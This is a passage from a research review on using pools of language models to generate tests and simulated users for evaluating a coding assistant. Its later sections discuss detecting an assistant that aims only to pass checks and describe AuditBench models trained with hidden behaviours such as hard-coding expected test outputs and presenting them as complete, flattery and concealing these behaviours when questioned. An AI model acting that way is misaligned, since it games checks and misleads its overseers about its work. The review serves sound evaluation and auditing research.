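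On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the reported correlation of 0.77 could come from the outcomes alone. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the estimate falls to between 0.4 and 0.5, while the reported correlation is 0.78. The rest may come from mistakes that the models share. It may also come from news that the crowd could follow and the models didn't have, since their prompts contained only the question and some background.

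Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people on these questions, or correlate how far each model departs from the crowd.

Estimation questions have fixed answers, so they avoid the problem of chance outcomes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on such questions correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Models from one family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. By Kish's correction, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers, and 30 from the same model to 1.1.

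The true answers can still make errors correlate here, because models that guess too close to the middle will all underestimate large quantities. When the researchers removed that trend from each model's average errors, the correlation between models fell only from 0.83 to 0.69. The models were small, and estimating quantities has little to do with writing tests, but this result is better evidence of shared error than the forecasting figure.

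### From shared answers to shared omissions

None of these studies asked models to write tests. Their findings apply to test generation only if models that answer other prompts alike also write similar tests, and if those tests leave out the same situations.

The first step is fairly safe. "Write a request to a coding assistant" is an open-ended prompt much like those Jiang and colleagues used, and there is no obvious reason why models would diverge on it. The most common requests from three developers' models will probably overlap a good deal, so an evaluator shouldn't count the three sets as independent.

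The second step is much weaker because these studies mostly describe what models often write, while an omission is something they never write. Suppose two generators each include full, accurate checks in 85% of their requests. In the other 15%, one generator always leaves the checks out, and the other always includes checks that contradict the instructions. If the evaluator draws one request from each, the two will match 72% of the time. If both generators instead leave the checks out in their other 15%, the requests will match about 75% of the time. The match rates are almost the same, even though the first pair of generators covers three situations and the second pair covers only two.

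Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test whether the models gave the same rare metaphors for time. They found that much of the variety came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors, and that 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. This is another reason to ask each model for a list of situations before it writes any requests.

Shared errors more directly affect a different part of the test, the expected result. If a generator is wrong about how a date function handles leap years, it may write a check that requires the wrong date. A second developer's model could easily make the same mistake, so a passing review from it is only limited evidence that the check is right. Running the function or reading its documentation would be safer.

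But a model can know something and still never put it in a test. Any of these models could explain that users sometimes forget to attach checks, yet all of them might write 300 requests in which nobody forgets. A multiple-choice score can't detect such omissions. The evaluator could look for them by having each model write a few hundred requests, then sorting the requests by the 18 combinations of checks and users to see which combinations only one model reached.

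## Answers and bugs found when several models share a fixed budget

Three models that write 300 requests each will almost always cover more situations than one model that writes 300, because they write three times as many requests. To test whether pooling models itself helps, researchers have to hold the total constant, so that each output from a second model replaces one from the first.

### Counting distinct answers by quality

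Liu and colleagues did this with the 18 open models they used for their router. Each question got 50 answers in total, from one model or from several. They dropped answers that meant the same as an earlier one and rated the rest from 1 to 10 for quality. Their score, *diversity coverage*, is

total quality of the distinct answers / highest possible total for that number of answers

The highest possible total for 50 answers is 500. A model scores 120/500, or 24%, whether it gives 40 distinct answers with an average quality of 3 or 24 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.

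On questions from real chats, the highest-scoring single model was OLMo 2 1B, a very small model that gave about 43 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues tested separately, scored slightly lower, at 21.1%, and gave 27 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.7.

| Who gives the 50 answers | Questions from real chats | Curated questions |
|---|---|---|
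| A random model for each question | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| The best single model | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| The two best models, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| The best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Using the two best models together gained 1.8 points on the chat questions, where both were OLMo models from the same developer. It lost 1.4 points on the curated questions, a set of 92 prompts such as a request for a funny joke, where the two best were a Qwen and a Llama from different developers. Two pairs are too few to prove much, but these results don't support the idea that adding a second developer is what helps.

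Even the gain of 1.8 points is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues picked the pair by its scores on the same questions they used to measure the gain. When they picked the pair on training questions and tested it on new ones, it scored 23.8%, the same as the best single model.

### How much of the hindsight score is luck

The 33.0% in the last row is 9.2 points above the best single model, but nobody can choose a model that way in practice, and part of the difference may be luck. If 18 models each give one batch of answers, the highest score will often belong to a model that happened to have a good batch.

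Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect on five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if the copy was right at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem with hindsight covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did. The gain was still 9.6 points on average after they shuffled the answers to each problem among the five copies, which removes any real difference between the copies. When they picked the best copy for each problem using half the answers and scored it on the other half, the gain fell to 2.0 points.

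Liu and colleagues' models differ from one another far more than five copies of one model do, so luck probably explains less of their 9.2 points. Their router, which chooses without such hindsight, reached 26.3% on questions it hadn't been trained on, so about 2.5 of the 9.2 points were predictable from the question. When the router was allowed two models for each question, the score rose only to 26.7%.

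The best model also depends heavily on the kind of question. OLMo 2 1B, the best model on the chat questions, scored 38.6% on the curated ones, barely better than a random choice, while Qwen3 14B scored 47.0%. An evaluator who picked a test generator from someone else's ranking could easily lose more than pooling would recover.

### Why a second model can lower the total

With a fixed budget, a second model is worth adding only if its outputs add more new material than the outputs they replace. Suppose one generator's first 150 requests to the coding assistant reach 10 of the 18 combinations of checks and users, and its next 150 would reach two more, for a total of 12. Suppose also that 150 requests from a second generator, used in place of that next batch, would reach eight combinations. If the first batch already reached five of those eight, the two generators together cover 13, so adding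 the second generator helps. If it already reached seven, they cover 11, and using the first generator alone is better.

Pooling helps most when the first model has begun to repeat itself and the second model is both good and different. About 43 of OLMo 2 1B's 50 answers were already distinct, so a second model could add at most about seven more. Because OLMo's answers were low in quality, a second model could raise the score mainly by giving better ones.

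Liu and colleagues also varied how many models shared the 50 answers, though on only ten questions. In one version they drew the models at random, and in the other they added them in order of their individual scores.

| Models sharing 50 answers | Random models: score | Random models: distinct answers | Best models first: score | Best models first: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 35.9 | 27.1% | 47.2 |
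| 2 | 21.9% | 37.7 | 27.0% | 43.6 |
| 5 | 22.9% | 39.1 | 25.4% | 40.6 |
| 10 | 24.3% | 38.1 | 27.2% | 38.9 |
| 18 | 24.3% | 36.6 | 22.5% | 34.9 |

Both versions in the bottom row use the same 18 models, but their scores differ by almost two points, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table could be noise. Allowing for that, random pools improve until they reach about ten models and then stop improving. Pools that start from the best model gain almost nothing as more models are added.

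The counts of distinct answers are even less encouraging. In random pools they peak at five models and then fall, and when the best model comes first they fall from the start. Higher-quality answers keep the scores up, probably because each model was listing answers, and those near the top of a list tend to be better than later ones. When 18 models share 50 answers, each contributes only two or three, and these are probably the obvious ones that other models also put first. An evaluator who wants unusual situations should be wary of splitting a budget among so many models.

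Adding models by their individual scores also has a flaw, because the second-best model may be good at the same things as the best. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves that if an evaluator starts with a fixed first model and repeatedly adds the model that covers the most questions the pool still fails, the extra coverage is at least 63% of what the best possible pool of that size could add. The proof assumes that every model in the pool answers every question, so adding a model never reduces coverage, and a given model adds the same amount or less as the pool grows. With a fixed budget, the guarantee no longer holds, because each new model takes outputs away from the others.

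### Pooling when the best model is unknown

A second experiment, in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), measured how well models covered human responses to three tasks: listing uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counted as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The experiment used five models from three developers, each at a low and a high temperature, which made ten configurations.

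When the ten configurations shared the budget of one, the mixture reached far more than the average configuration did on the first two tasks and somewhat more on the third. It beat the best configuration only on the word lists, by 67.6% to 66.6%. The best configuration did better on the rope task, by 62.2% to 56.1%, and on the stories, by 55.3% to 54.4%. An equally large sample of other people's responses reached about 89% on every task. The models reached less than the people did even when the researchers kept everything the ten configurations wrote, which was ten times as many outputs as in the human sample.

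This comparison is somewhat unfair to pooling. Half of the mixture came from low-temperature configurations, which on their own averaged 20.8% on the rope task, compared with 49.5% for the high-temperature ones. A mixture of the five high-temperature configurations might have beaten the best single one, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a mixture.

The results also support pooling more strongly than the averages suggest. A mixture is rarely the best option, but it protects an evaluator who doesn't yet know which generator suits the task. Qwen2.5 7B at high temperature was the best configuration on the word lists and the stories, so an evaluator might reasonably have chosen it for the rope task too, where it reached 37.2% and the mixture reached 56.1%. Ministral 8B was the best on the rope task but reached only 44.8% on the word lists, compared with 67.6% for the mixture. This protection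 matters less once a small trial has shown which generator to use.

### Bugs in contest programs

Programming contests allow a more reliable count, because a test either exposes a wrong program or doesn't. Ma and colleagues found that test suites written by language models missed many more bugs in programs written by people than in programs written by models. When they mapped the errors, those in models' programs clustered tightly, while those in people's programs were spread widely. A suite can therefore look thorough when an evaluator tries it on other models' programs and still have large gaps.

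The suites missed errors in code written by models as well as by people, which matters to someone testing a coding assistant. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses model-generated inputs, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

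As in the earlier results, adding more random tests did little to close the gaps. On problems from the site AtCoder, 100 random tests caught 82.9% of people's incorrect solutions. When the model could study people's incorrect solutions as well as their correct ones, 50 tests caught 93.8%. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the incorrect solutions it studied came from the same collection as those used for scoring.

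Ma and colleagues then mixed random tests from different models. They counted a test suite as successful on a problem only if it caught every known wrong solution. The score is the share of problems on which the suite succeeds, averaged over suite sizes up to 50 tests. On problems from the site Codeforces, DeepSeek-V3's tests scored 0.201 and Qwen2.5 72B's scored 0.169. The mixed tests scored 0.263.

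This is the most encouraging result for pooling in either kind of experiment, and the strict score makes it more relevant. If a problem has 40 wrong solutions and the tests miss even one, the problem counts as a failure, so the score is sensitive to the faults that a single generator keeps missing. For the same reason, a gain of 0.06 may come from catching fairly few extra bugs.

The experiment is still thin evidence about mixing developers, because it had only three models, and two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, come from the same company. Ma and colleagues say only that mixing "frequently" helped, and they don't state how many tests each model contributed to a mixture. On the Codeforces problems, their method based on people's solutions scored 0.320 without mixing, so a new source of information helped more than a second model did.

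Which model writes the tests can matter more than either. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) had 19 models write tests for 500 Codeforces problems, each with 200 wrong human solutions. Twenty tests from Gemma 3 12B caught 65.3% of the wrong solutions. Twenty from Qwen3 32B caught 95.7%, and five from Qwen3 32B caught 82.3%.

They didn't pool the models, but their figures show how much a second model would have to add. Qwen3 32B caught 92.6% of wrong solutions with its first ten tests and another 3.1 points with its second ten. To do better, another model writing the second ten would have to catch more than 3.1 of the remaining 7.4 points, or about 42% of the wrong solutions that Qwen3 32B had missed. Gemma 3 12B caught 61.0% of all wrong solutions with ten tests, but the ones Qwen3 32B missed are probably harder than average.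 An evaluator who had started with Gemma 3 12B, however, would have caught far more wrong solutions by giving half of the budget to Qwen3 32B.

A pool also wastes money on any model whose tests don't run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) measured how many small planted faults each model's suites caught. DeepSeek Chat's suites ran for only 17.8% of classes, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.2. Among suites that ran, DeepSeek Chat's caught 94.6% of the faults and GPT-5.2's caught 90.7%. If a suite that doesn't run counts as catching nothing, those figures fall to roughly 17% and 71%.

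### When no correct program marks the fault

The contest experiments all rely on a correct program. The evaluator runs it on the same input as the program being tested, and any difference in output reveals a bug. The evaluator has no similar reference for checking the coding assistant's goal, because both of the assistant's possible goals can lead to the same correct code.

Even ordinary bugs are much harder to detect without a correct program to compare against. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in code written by five models, then had a model write tests for the faulty programs. About a third of the time, the tests included an input on which the faulty program behaved differently from the correct one. But the tests' own expected results caught only 1–2% of the faults, because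 models that see a faulty program tend to record its behavior as the expected result. When the researchers hid the code and had the model write tests from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average, but most faults still went undetected.

A pool of generators might have the same problem with goals, producing many requests on which the two goals lead to different code without anyone noticing. The safest remedy is to build the answer into the request, as Zhong and colleagues did with checks that contradict the instructions. This works only for differences the evaluator has already thought of.

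Otherwise someone has to judge the response, and the judge may be another pool of models. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that asks Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 how likely it is that a failed test reveals a real bug, and takes the median of their answers. The median limits the effect of one outlying estimate, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the models share. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) found that when three older models voted on yes-or-no questions, the vote usually scored between the best and the worst of them.

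Without a reliable judge, counting what each generator finds can favor a generator that writes faulty checks. Suppose three generators write 100 requests each, and the third attaches a faulty check to ten of its requests. The assistant's correct code fails those ten checks, and the evaluator records ten failures that neither of the other generators found. The third generator then looks the most valuable because of its mistakes. Someone should therefore read any failure that only one generator produced before crediting that generator for it.

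The detection rates probably won't apply to detecting goals either. Before Hamidi and colleagues removed the easy faults, the median fault changed the program's behaviour on about a third of the tests. An assistant that aims to pass the checks may behave perfectly on nearly every request, so 50 tests could reveal much less about its goal than they would about a fault in a contest program.

An evaluator can borrow this method of comparison. It needs some assistants deliberately trained towards known wrong goals, although such goals may be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident. With a budget of 300 requests, the evaluator could request 50 tests from each of three generators and run them on half of these assistants. The remaining 150 requests could then go to the generator whose tests caught the most assistants that the others missed, or to the best generator overall if the others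 had added nothing. Results on the other half of the assistants would show whether the chosen generator's lead was due to chance.

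## Coverage of what real users do

Contest problems come with faulty programs that can be used to judge the tests. The nearest equivalent for simulated users is a record of real users. If people in a log paste in an error message with no explanation, and no simulated user does, the evaluator has found an omission without having to think of it first. Researchers have made such comparisons for base models, pooled models and personas.

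### Turning conversations into a distribution

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, they gave a simulator a summary of what the real user wanted, and the simulator then held a new conversation with an assistant. They mentioned in the prompt that users make typos, dislike typing and reveal information gradually.

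A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved. The descriptions covered how users made requests and reacted to answers, what background they gave, their style, and the purpose of each message, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. The model had to leave out the topic, so a request for a website and one for a spreadsheet macro could get the same description. An embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 500 groups, each for one kind of behaviour.

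The last step compares how real and simulated users are spread over the clusters. Let P be the share of real users in a cluster, Q the share of simulated users, and M the average of the two. Then

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over all the clusters. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they have no cluster in common. If simulated users matched real ones perfectly in 65% of conversations and shared no clusters with them in the other 35%, it would be about 0.24.

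As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals. The divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025 when each set has 5,000 conversations spread over 500 clusters, so the method detected little or no difference between the two groups.

The clusters also made sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two from the same cluster, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators changed little with other embedding models and with anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters.

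The result changed a great deal when the researchers embedded the conversations themselves instead of the descriptions. Every simulator then looked close to real users, because the simulated and real users were discussing the same tasks. An evaluator relying on ordinary text similarity would have concluded there was hardly any gap between them.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators. Twenty-two were general-purpose models with a prompt, and two had extra training to imitate users. The table shows how much some of them diverged from real users.

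| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained to imitate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.387 | 0.579 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

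Even the best simulator was about nine times as far from real coding users as other real users were. Larger simulators weren't always closer to real users. On coding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.423 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.469.

On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating people who reject a solution, ask for another or point out an error. It rarely imitated people who send terse messages and give orders, and it invented many who greet the assistant, thank it warmly and say goodbye.

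Some of this probably makes little difference to a test. A coding assistant is unlikely to change its goal because a user thanks it. When Mehri and colleagues scored each kind of behaviour separately, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding was 0.417 for communication style but only 0.163 for the way users make requests. The largest gaps may therefore not be the most important. Terseness could still matter, because a user who types six words will usually leave out a requirement.

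The study also doesn't test whether a simulator can come up with tasks, because each one received a real user's goal. An evaluator who asks a model for 300 requests needs it to think of the tasks as well, and a model with a low divergence in this study could still propose the same dozen tasks repeatedly.

### Mixing two simulators

Many of the simulators resembled one another. When Mehri and colleagues compared every pair on both tasks, the divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons. Models from the same family tended to be the most alike, and this family effect was clearer than in the studies of similar answers and shared errors. UserLM-8b differed most from the others, followed by GPT-5.4 mini.

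They then mixed pairs of simulators by choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. The total stayed at 5,000 conversations, the same as for a single simulator. The table shows five of the eleven pairs, with their divergence from real coding users. The middle column is the average of the two simulators' separate scores.

| Pair | Better one alone | Average of the two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
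| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.226 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8b | 0.343 | 0.346 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.257 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.248 | 0.306 | 0.291 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.362 | 0.346 |

The best mixture, Gemini with GPT-5.4, improved on Gemini alone by 0.020 with no extra conversations, but this closed only about a tenth of the distance to the real-user reference.

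Mehri and colleagues attribute the poor result for Gemma and Claude Haiku to their similarity, but judging by the table, this seems to be only part of the reason. If the clusters stay fixed, a mixture can't be further from real users than the average of its two members, so it is more useful to compare how far each mixture falls below that average. The mixture of Gemma and Claude Haiku fell 0.016 below, not much less than the 0.021 for Gemini and GPT-5.4. It was worse than Gemma alone mainly because Claude Haiku was a much weaker simulator.

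Differences in behaviour do help, though. The two mixtures with UserLM-8b in the table scored about 0.04 lower, which is better, than the average of their two models. That was enough for the mixture with gpt-oss-120b, which was about as good as UserLM-8b, to beat either model alone, but the mixture with GPT-5.4 was held back by UserLM-8b's lower quality and did not beat GPT-5.4 alone. As with answers and bugs, a second model has to be good as well as different. The experiment mixed no more than two models, so it doesn't show what adding more would do.

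### Base models as users

Mehri and colleagues made one preliminary comparison of a base model with its chat version, on writing tasks only. The base version of Qwen3.5 4B had a divergence of 0.557, compared with 0.609 for the chat version (lower is better). The base version also did better than every Qwen3.5 chat model in the study, including the 122-billion-parameter model, which had a divergence of 0.579. But GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.479 with an ordinary prompt, so a strong chat model may still be the better choice if the only base models available are small.

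Kang and colleagues compared more pairs but gave the models an easier task, which was to write only the user's next message in a real conversation. Besides the Reddit threads, they used WildChat and another set of chats with AI models, travel-planning conversations between two people, and enquiries to a booking service.

The base models scored high on MAUVE, which compares generated messages with people's, except that Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.86 on WildChat. Every base model, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher than its chat version. The chat and reasoning models scored between 0.46 and 0.87.

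The advantage was less consistent on the booking enquiries, which follow a more predictable pattern. Both Qwen2.5 chat models scored slightly higher there than their base versions. The 14-billion-parameter chat model, for example, scored 0.75 and its base version 0.71. The chat models also came closer to people in how often they gave information, made requests or said thank you.

The travel conversations gave the result most relevant to test writing. Each traveller had a private list of preferences, such as a budget or a liking for live music. Real people expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for users simulated by base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for users simulated by chat models. Part of the difference comes from the counting, because chat models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to spot. Still, a simulated user who states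 every requirement at once is a problem for testing the coding assistant, because the evaluator wants to know what the assistant does when the user leaves out something the checks don't cover.

In the tandem method, a chat model picks among a base model's drafts. Whether adding this selector helped depended on the base model. On the booking enquiries, it raised Mistral's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87, but the same selector lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.71 to 0.40.

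Every prompt in this study also contained a real conversation, usually with earlier messages from the same person, so the base model had a sample of someone's writing to continue. A test generator has to write the opening message without such a sample.

Naous and colleagues found that base models may be much weaker in that situation. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting a text. Given a summary of what the user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48 on real WildChat messages, compared with 21 for the chat version. Kang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection, with 4.3 for the base version and 5.3 for the chat version. The disagreement could be because Kang and colleagues skipped opening messages, while Naous and colleagues included them. The two teams may also have formatted the conversations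 differently. Neither team tested these explanations, so an evaluator should check a base model's opening messages separately from its replies.

### Models trained to be users

UserLM-8b is the larger of the two models that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, starting from a base model. The extra training cut its perplexity on WildChat to 4.3. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that it hadn't trained on, its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

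UserLM-8b also behaved more like a real user than GPT-4o did when playing one. Its opening messages shared about as few words with one another as real people's did, while GPT-4o's shared far more. On a 0-to-100 scale for ending conversations where the real user had, UserLM-8b scored 63.5 and GPT-4o scored 1.4.

Naous and colleagues then had these simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored an average of 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied the length of its conversations more, and often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function.

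They describe the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant performs, which may be right. But UserLM-8b also revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o as the user, and an assistant can't meet a requirement that the user never mentions. Real people leave things out too, but unless they attempt the same 65 tasks, we can't tell whether UserLM-8b leaves out about as much as they do or just makes the tasks harder.

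UserLM-8b's strong result on writing in Mehri and colleagues' comparison needs similar caution. Its 0.411 was the lowest of all 24 simulators, but it had trained on WildChat, which was also the source of the real conversations in that comparison. It may have seen many of the same conversations, and at the least it had learned from the same population of users. On coding, where it had the same advantage, it was well behind the best prompted models.

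### Why a new persona may keep the same habits

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) applied the same kind of clustering to personas. It used the 5,000 coding conversations from Mehri and colleagues' study, with five models simulating users. In one condition, the model received only the user's goal and some general instructions. In another, it also received a PersonaHub persona, drawn at random from 5,855 that suited coding tasks. A third condition used attributes drawn from real conversations.

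The attributes came from 600 other coding conversations in WildChat. GPT-5 mini read the first 60 in groups of 12 and listed similarities and differences in the users' behaviour, each supported by a quotation. It then read the rest, adding new attributes as it found them. The shorter of two final lists had 84 attributes. About 90% of the users didn't include a greeting, 69% expected complete code, and 61% phrased their request as a command.

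Next they built 5,000 profiles by drawing attributes one at a time. Each draw depended on the attributes already chosen, so that habits that occur together in real users would usually occur together in the profiles. The simulator received the attributes, often with a short quotation for each from a real user who showed it.

The table gives the share of real behaviour clusters that contained at least one simulated user.

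| Simulator | Goal only | With a PersonaHub persona | With attributes from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 58.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 40.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40.2% | 35.7% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 25.6% | 73.0% |

Personas reduced coverage for four of the five models and raised it slightly for Kimi K2.6. The changes were only three to six percentage points, which is weak evidence that personas make coverage worse, but much better evidence that thousands of different personas did not produce the variety found in real users.

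A likely reason is that a persona describes who someone is but not how they behave in a conversation. "A hospital pharmacist who maintains a stock database" doesn't specify whether the pharmacist pastes in code, replies in two words or gives up after one bad answer. The model has to fill in those habits, and it may give every persona the same ones.

Adding more personas can't correct that. Suppose half of real users are terse, but the model makes only 2% of its simulated users terse, whatever their job. With five thousand different jobs, still only 2% of the simulated users will be terse. This would be easy to miss in the earlier studies of wording, because the pharmacist and a games developer would mention different things while behaving the same way.

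However, the experiment's prompt let the persona affect only the user's knowledge, vocabulary, assumptions and style, not the task. If an evaluator lets each persona choose what to ask for, the pharmacist and the games developer may well bring different tasks, but this study didn't measure how much that would add. The filter for suitable personas probably also removed people with no obvious connection to programming, such as the florist with a database.

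The attributes raised coverage for every model, and by more than 30 points for three of them. This is the largest improvement in any of these comparisons with real users, but the test favoured the method. The attributes described how users make requests, give background and react to answers, which is mostly what the clusters measure, and they came from the same collection as the real conversations in the test. Some of the benefit may also have come from the quotations, since Triaridis and colleagues didn't test the attributes without them.

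A longer list of 465 attributes did no better overall. It raised coverage by three points for Qwen3.8 27B, lowered it by five for GPT-5 mini, and changed it less for the others. So a short list of common habits provided most of the gain.

GPT-5.5's divergence from real users fell from 0.517 to 0.309 with the shorter list. The older GPT-5.4 had a lower divergence, 0.248, with no attributes in Mehri and colleagues' study, but the two studies' figures can't be compared. Triaridis and colleagues used a different assistant, used different models to describe and embed the conversations, and reconstructed the summaries of users' goals themselves. An evaluator should therefore recalculate the reference figure for real users before judging a new simulator.

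For the coding assistant, an evaluator could take a few hundred real support requests and record whether the users attached checks, ran the code themselves, or came back when it failed. The generator could then write requests for simulated users with different combinations of those habits, with or without giving each user a job and a name.

### Situations that no user has been in yet

Simulated users that perfectly matched recorded conversations would behave as people did at the time of recording. Such a match is useful for estimating how often an assistant fails in ordinary use. It is a poor target when the evaluator is looking for a proxy goal, because recorded conversations probably resemble the ones developers use in training, where the proxy and the intended goal nearly always agree.

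WildChat records conversations that people had with ChatGPT and GPT-4 through a public chatbot. Mehri and colleagues expect that software developers are overrepresented among its users, so it should be a good record of people asking for code. But it almost certainly contains nobody who left an assistant working overnight with permission to edit its own checks, so a simulator could reach all 500 clusters without writing a test of that situation.

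The divergence even counts such tests as errors, because they describe behaviour that real users don't show. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be desirable when testing rare or hostile inputs, but their method doesn't separate useful departures from useless ones. The penalty is small. If an evaluator started with a perfect match and replaced 5% of the conversations with ones from a new situation, the divergence would rise from 0 to only about 0.018, which is below the figure for two groups of real users. Still, an evaluator who kept adjusting a generator to lower the divergence would tend to remove those conversations. The share of real clusters reached is a safer score for this purpose, since it doesn't penalise extra situations.

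Drawing attributes from real users leaves similar gaps. Triaridis and colleagues dropped any attribute that appeared in fewer than eight of their 600 conversations, so a habit shared by 1% of users would usually disappear. Their method can combine common habits in ways that no recorded user did, but it can't supply a permission or a tool that none of them had.

An evaluator could add invented situations, such as "the assistant can edit its own checks" or "nobody will look until morning", to the list of habits taken from real users. The generator could then combine these situations with a user who writes six words and never says hello. The user would be fairly realistic even though the situation is invented. However, the evaluator still has to think of the situation, and can't check how people behave in it until some people have been in it.

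## Results from audits of language models

In an *audit*, one model talks to another (the target), follows up on anything odd and reports what seems wrong. Unlike a log of past conversations, an audit can put the target in situations that no user has been in yet, so it comes closest to what an evaluator needs when looking for a proxy goal. But audits are hard to score, because nobody knows what problems an ordinary target has.

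### Models with planted behaviours

To test audits against known answers, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others respond to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the outputs the checks expect, then present the result as a complete solution. This behaviour is the closest of the 14 to the coding assistant's proxy goal.

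Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from fictional documents about an assistant that behaves that way. Further training taught all four not to admit to it. Sheshadri and colleagues got confessions from the document-trained models on about 51% of test prompts before this further training and on about 2% after the stronger of its two versions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it made up to ten guesses, and a language model graded whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. This is a generous standard, since wrong guesses were not penalised. Every set-up had 16 runs on each target.

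| Tool added to chat | Investigator uses the tool itself | A second model writes varied inputs for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Target writes the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Target continues plain text | about 35% | 58.0% |

In the middle row's tool, which Sheshadri and colleagues call "user persona sampling", the target itself writes the user's next message. That message may reveal things the target has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Despite the name, this isn't persona conditioning, because nobody describes a person to a test generator.

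In one planted behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so an investigator who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual. When the target had to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. The investigator then posed as such a user and saw the difference. With a second model writing the inputs, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

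The tool supplied a situation the investigator had been leaving out, but it could do so only because the situation was in the training data. A coding assistant that learned to aim for passing the checks would probably write users like those in its training data, and for most of those users, passing the checks is the same as writing correct code.

The experiment can't show whether the rise from 35% to more than 50% came from more varied inputs or just from more inputs. Investigators who had the plain-text tool never used it in two-thirds of their runs, so the second model gave the target many more inputs as well as more varied ones. AuditBench also doesn't show whether a base model or another developer's model would do better, because none of the 13 set-ups changes which model writes the inputs.

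The gains also depended on how the targets had learned their behaviour. With the second model's help, the plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. The overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models. On the conversation-trained models trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

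### Different audits, different findings

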